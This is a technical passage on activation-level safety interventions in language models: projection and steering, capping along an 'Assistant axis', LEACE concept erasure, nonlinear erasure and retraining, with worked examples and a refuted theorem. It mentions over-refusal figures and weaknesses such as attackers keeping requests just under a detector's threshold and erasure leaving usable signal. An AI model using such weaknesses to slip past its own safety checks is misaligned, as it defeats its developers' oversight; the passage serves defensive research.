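Some nonconvex regions are easier to handle, but projection onto them can still move similar requests far apart. Take the earlier rule that forbids information with danger d above 4 unless the asker's authorisation a is at least 7, and suppose that activations encode both scores linearly. A request at (d, a) = (6, 4.9) is 2 away from the low-danger strip and 2.1 away from the authorised strip, so projection moves it to (4, 4.9). A request at (6, 5.1) is slightly closer to the authorised strip, so it moves to (6, 7). The two requests were 0.2 apart before projection and are 2.9 apart afterwards.

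The second destination has a more serious problem than instability. Projection there leaves the danger unchanged but changes the model's representation of who is asking, so the model may go on as if the asker had shown credentials. The definition of a nearest point doesn't favour lowering danger over raising authorisation. The same problem can arise with a flat boundary. If a request is permissible whenever d ≤ a + 3, projection moves one at (8, 2) to (6.5, 3.5), half by lowering the danger and half by adding authorisation the asker hasn't shown.

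Steering in a fixed direction until the activation becomes permissible removes the instability here. Along the diagonal that lowers d and raises a equally, the two requests end at (4, 6.9) and (4.1, 7), only 0.14 apart. But this rule also adds authorisation that the request did not have. A designer could instead lower d alone and accept a jump at a = 7, where the policy itself changes abruptly. Unlike the nearest-point rule, fixed-direction steering needs a direction with a known meaning.

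### Capping the Assistant axis

Activation capping is the best-tested of the clamping methods here, although the half-space it uses is not a region of harmless requests. Lu and colleagues started from a finding that models sometimes drift from the helpful assistant their developers trained them to be. They asked models to play 275 roles, such as a bard or a ghost, and averaged the activations for each. They then computed the Assistant axis by taking the average activation when the model answers as itself and subtracting the average over the roles it fully plays.

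Lu and colleagues capped Qwen 3 32B at 8 of its 64 layers and Llama 3.3 70B at 16 of its 80, because capping a single layer had too little effect. On 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with an instruction to play a character, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. Scores on four benchmarks for instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. They chose the layers and the threshold by their results on these tests, so the figures may be somewhat inflated. When they replayed a few long conversations in which a model had encouraged a user's delusions or suicidal thoughts, the capped model responded more appropriately.

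The threshold was the 25th percentile of scores across all the sample responses. That is about the average score of the model's ordinary replies, so the cap probably also slightly changes many replies that were already fine.

A half-space defined by a cutoff along the assistant axis can't separate harmful roles from harmless ones that are equally far from the assistant. An angel and a demon are about equally far from it, but Lu and colleagues found that playing the demon led to more harmful responses. Across roles, the score on this axis in one turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful responses in the next. Responses at the assistant's end of the axis were rarely harmful, so it is a reasonable place to move activations, but much of the region that the cap excludes is harmless too.

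The threshold also depends on the language of the conversation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds set on English text do not transfer to other languages. If a language's ordinary replies score below the English threshold, the cap will alter them even though they need no correction. This resembles the problem with harmful images, where one direction worked for both kinds of input but each needed its own threshold.

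### Linear erasure and its guarantee

Erasure has a different aim. Instead of moving an activation into a region, it tries to make activations from different classes indistinguishable. The standard linear method is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, from Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average of all activations. W is a whitening matrix, which evens out the variation across directions. P projects onto the directions that correlate with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

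With two classes, the formula is easier to read. If δ is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations, and if Σ has an inverse, it becomes

r(x) = x − [s · (x − μ) / (s · δ)] δ, with s = Σ⁻¹δ.

LEACE reads the concept along s and removes it along δ. These directions differ when the entries of an activation are correlated. Suppose the first entry is a label of ±1 plus a topic score n, and the second entry is n alone. The two labels are equally common, and n is independent of the label, with mean 0 and variance 1. Setting the first entry to zero gives (0, n), an average squared change of 2. LEACE subtracts only the label, which gives (n, n), an average squared change of 1. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other affine map with the same guarantee changes activations less on average.

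The guarantee is that, after erasure, no linear predictor can do better than the best constant guess under any convex loss, such as the one used to train linear probes. This holds exactly when all classes have the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because, for a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the average prediction for that class. A linear predictor's average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class's average activation, so if the classes share that average, the predictor does no better than making that one prediction for every input.

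Belrose and colleagues tested the method on gender in BERT, an older language model. After erasure, linear classifiers predicted a person's gender from a short biography no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer of larger models. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no effect. So models rely on some information that linear methods can remove. The experiments did not include harmfulness.

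### When the class averages coincide

Suppose harmful requests form two tight clusters of equal size, poisonings around (−3, 0) and frauds around (3, 0), and harmless requests lie around the origin. Both classes average (0, 0), so δ is zero. The guarantee already holds, and LEACE changes nothing. Yet a classifier that flags any request with x² > 2 separates the classes perfectly.

Even a linear classifier can still detect some harmful requests in this case. Flagging every request with x > 1.5 catches all the frauds and no harmless requests, which gives 75% accuracy if half of the requests are harmful. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because accuracy is not a convex loss, but "perfect" linear erasure can still leave a usable linear detector.

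AUROC can also remain high. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can be informative by that measure even when the class averages are equal. If three quarters of the harmful requests were at (−1, 0) and one quarter at (3, 0), the averages would still coincide, but a linear score that rises towards the left would rank a harmful request above a harmless one 75% of the time.

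Steering along the difference in means fails, as erasure does, because the two means are equal. Steering along the horizontal axis moves one cluster towards the harmless requests and the other away from them.

The means of harmful and harmless requests are unlikely to coincide exactly in a real model, and many studies have found clear differences between them. A more realistic version puts the harmful clusters at (−3, 1) and (3, 1). LEACE then removes the vertical difference and leaves the horizontal arrangement intact. Llorente-Saguer found little remaining signal after removing a harm direction, but searched for it with another linear direction, which is poorly suited to finding two clusters on opposite sides.

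Removing the whole horizontal axis would make the classes indistinguishable, but it would also remove the difference between poisoning and fraud and anything else the axis encodes. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) describes the general risk that, when a model encodes a concept nonlinearly, a linear projection will have to remove extra dimensions that hold unrelated information.

Projection works for this arrangement. The harmless requests lie between the harmful ones, so designers can take the strip from x = −1.5 to x = 1.5 as the permissible region. The strip is convex, and two caps, one on each side, are enough to enforce it. If the harmful requests lay between the harmless ones instead, projection would fail as well.

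### Naming the harm before answering

A developer can also change the model to make its boundary easier to use. In *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewrote the responses in a safety training set so that the model reasons about which harmful concept a request involves before deciding how to respond. They argue that interventions often fail on unfamiliar jailbreaks because harmful and harmless representations are entangled, and that this training untangles them.

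Their evidence for a curved boundary is a plot of layer 16 activations from Llama 3.1 8B, projected by principal component analysis onto the two directions in which they vary most. No straight line in the plot separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts. This is weak evidence about the full 4,096-dimensional space, because a flat boundary there could depend on a direction in which activations vary little, which the plot would omit.

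The behavioural results are stronger. According to the project page for *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Qwen 2.5 7B did better on both measures below with the rewritten data than with the original data. The over-refusal figures come from 250 safe prompts.

| Training data | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0% | 32.8% |
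| Rewritten | 16.8% | 21.2% |

If the training had only moved the model's refusal threshold, it would have improved one measure and worsened the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average jailbreak success rate after training was 10.5%. The rate was lowest, at 2.5%, for requests written in a cipher, and reached 17.1% for PAIR, an attack in which another language model repeatedly revises the prompt.

Yang and colleagues also replaced the specific concepts in the training data with one generic phrase, such as "violation of ethical guidelines". Every type of jailbreak then succeeded more often, so naming the particular harm seems to help. But the training may work simply because the model reasons about the request before answering it. Researchers could run the pooled-probe test before and after training to find out whether a straighter boundary is the cause.

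### Is perfect erasure impossible?

Yang and colleagues motivate their training with a theorem about any map r whose output is statistically independent of the label. According to the theorem, unless r is constant, it changes the activations more, by average squared distance, than replacing every activation with the overall average μ. Since that replacement destroys all information, erasure would be impossible without losing useful information.

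The theorem as stated is false. One counterexample is an activation with two entries, a label Z that is +1 or −1 with equal probability and an independent number N with mean 0 and variance 1. The map that sets the first entry to zero gives (0, N), which is independent of the label and not constant, and its average squared change is 1. The constant map that sends everything to (0, 0) has an average squared change of 1 + 1 = 2. The theorem requires the first map's average squared change to be larger than the constant map's.

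Writing out the average squared change shows where the argument fails:

E‖r(X) − X‖² = E‖X − μ‖² + E‖r(X) − μ‖² − 2E[(r(X) − μ) · (X − μ)].

In the example, the three terms are 2, 1 and −2. The proof in the preprint sets the last term to zero by substituting "constant given the label" for "independent of the label". An output that is independent of the label can still vary with the rest of the request.

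The theorem still fails when the boundary is curved. Suppose the three clusters have a second entry that is independent of harm and has variance 1. If half the requests are harmful, setting the first entry to zero erases harm completely, with an average squared change of 4.5, compared with 5.5 for the constant map.

*Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* still makes the broader claim that erasure without loss is infeasible "in the general non-linear setting". The claim appears in the abstract of the version accepted in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, and in the abstract of the preprint's July 2026 revision. The project page states the theorem in the form tested here. The theorem's failure does not affect the measured benefits of the training, but it removes one of the arguments for expecting other methods to fail.

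A weaker claim is true, namely that erasing all information about harm must damage any useful information correlated with it. In a dataset where nearly every chemistry question is harmful, an activation that encodes the topic also encodes a good deal about harm. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* likewise describes an apparent trade-off between erasing a concept and keeping other information. The damage depends on how harm is correlated with other features, and it can arise even if the boundary is flat.

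### What the remedies cost

If a single direction or threshold isn't enough, there are four main alternatives.

| Remedy | What it relies on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steer different cases differently | A detector that tells the cases apart | Jumps between cases, and a new target for attackers |
| Enforce several constraints | A convex permissible region | A search at each token |
| Erase nonlinearly | Harm that varies independently of the rest | A second network, with no guarantee about its training |
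| Retrain the model | A boundary that stays simple on new prompts | New training data and longer replies |

For the three clusters, steering by case could mean subtracting (3, 0) from any activation with x > 1.5 and adding (3, 0) to any with x < −1.5. This puts both harmful clusters at the origin. But an activation at x = 1.4 stays where it is while one at x = 1.6 moves to x = −1.4, so a gap of 0.2 becomes 2.8. An attacker can also try to keep a request just below the detector's threshold. In real models, task-specific steering removed many correct refusals, and a long conversation can reverse a steering vector's effect.

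Several constraints avoid such jumps as long as the permissible region is convex, but enforcing each one once may not satisfy them all. Suppose an activation (x, y) is permissible if y ≤ 0 and y ≥ x. Starting from (2, 1), clamping to the first constraint gives (2, 0), and clamping to the second then gives (1, 1), which violates the first again. Repeating the two steps halves the coordinates each time and approaches (0, 0), the nearest permissible point. With dozens of constraints, running such a search at every token becomes slow, as it did for the Safety Polytope. And if exceptions make the permissible region nonconvex, no intersection of half-spaces can reproduce it.

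Nonlinear erasers could in principle remove a concept whatever the shape of its region. For years, their main weakness was that they protected only against the kinds of classifier they were trained against. The method in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) stopped specific nonlinear classifiers from finding a concept, but other nonlinear classifiers still found it. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the problem largely open and warns that nonlinear erasers may also damage unrelated information. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding a concept from every possible classifier without such damage is computationally intractable, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

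Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, give conditions under which nonlinear erasure loses nothing else. They assume that each activation X is a one-to-one function of two independent parts, the concept C and everything else, U. Their method trains two networks together. An encoder turns X into an erased representation Z, and a decoder tries to rebuild X from Z and C. Training minimises

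reconstruction error + λ × dependence between Z and C,

where λ sets the balance. If the reconstruction is perfect and Z is fully independent of C, then Z keeps all the information in U. The decoder can also steer. Given the Z of a harmful request and the label "harmless", it would produce the activation of a harmless counterpart.

In tests on attributes such as gender, Simai and colleagues report a better balance between erasure and usefulness than earlier methods. They acknowledge that real training may not reach the ideal conditions, but a simulation suggested that small departures from independence do little harm.

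Harmfulness may be further from meeting these conditions than gender is. The method requires each value of U to make sense with both labels, so a poisoning request and a fraud request must have different harmless counterparts. For the poisoning request, the counterpart might be a question about treating a poisoning. The three-cluster example has no separate counterparts, because both harmful clusters would have to map to the single harmless one, and the difference between them would be lost.

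Retraining avoids finding a counterpart for each request, but it changes the whole model. Yang and colleagues' approach requires rewritten training responses and extra reasoning in each reply. Developers would also have to refit their existing probes, thresholds and steering vectors, because training can rotate the directions these rely on.
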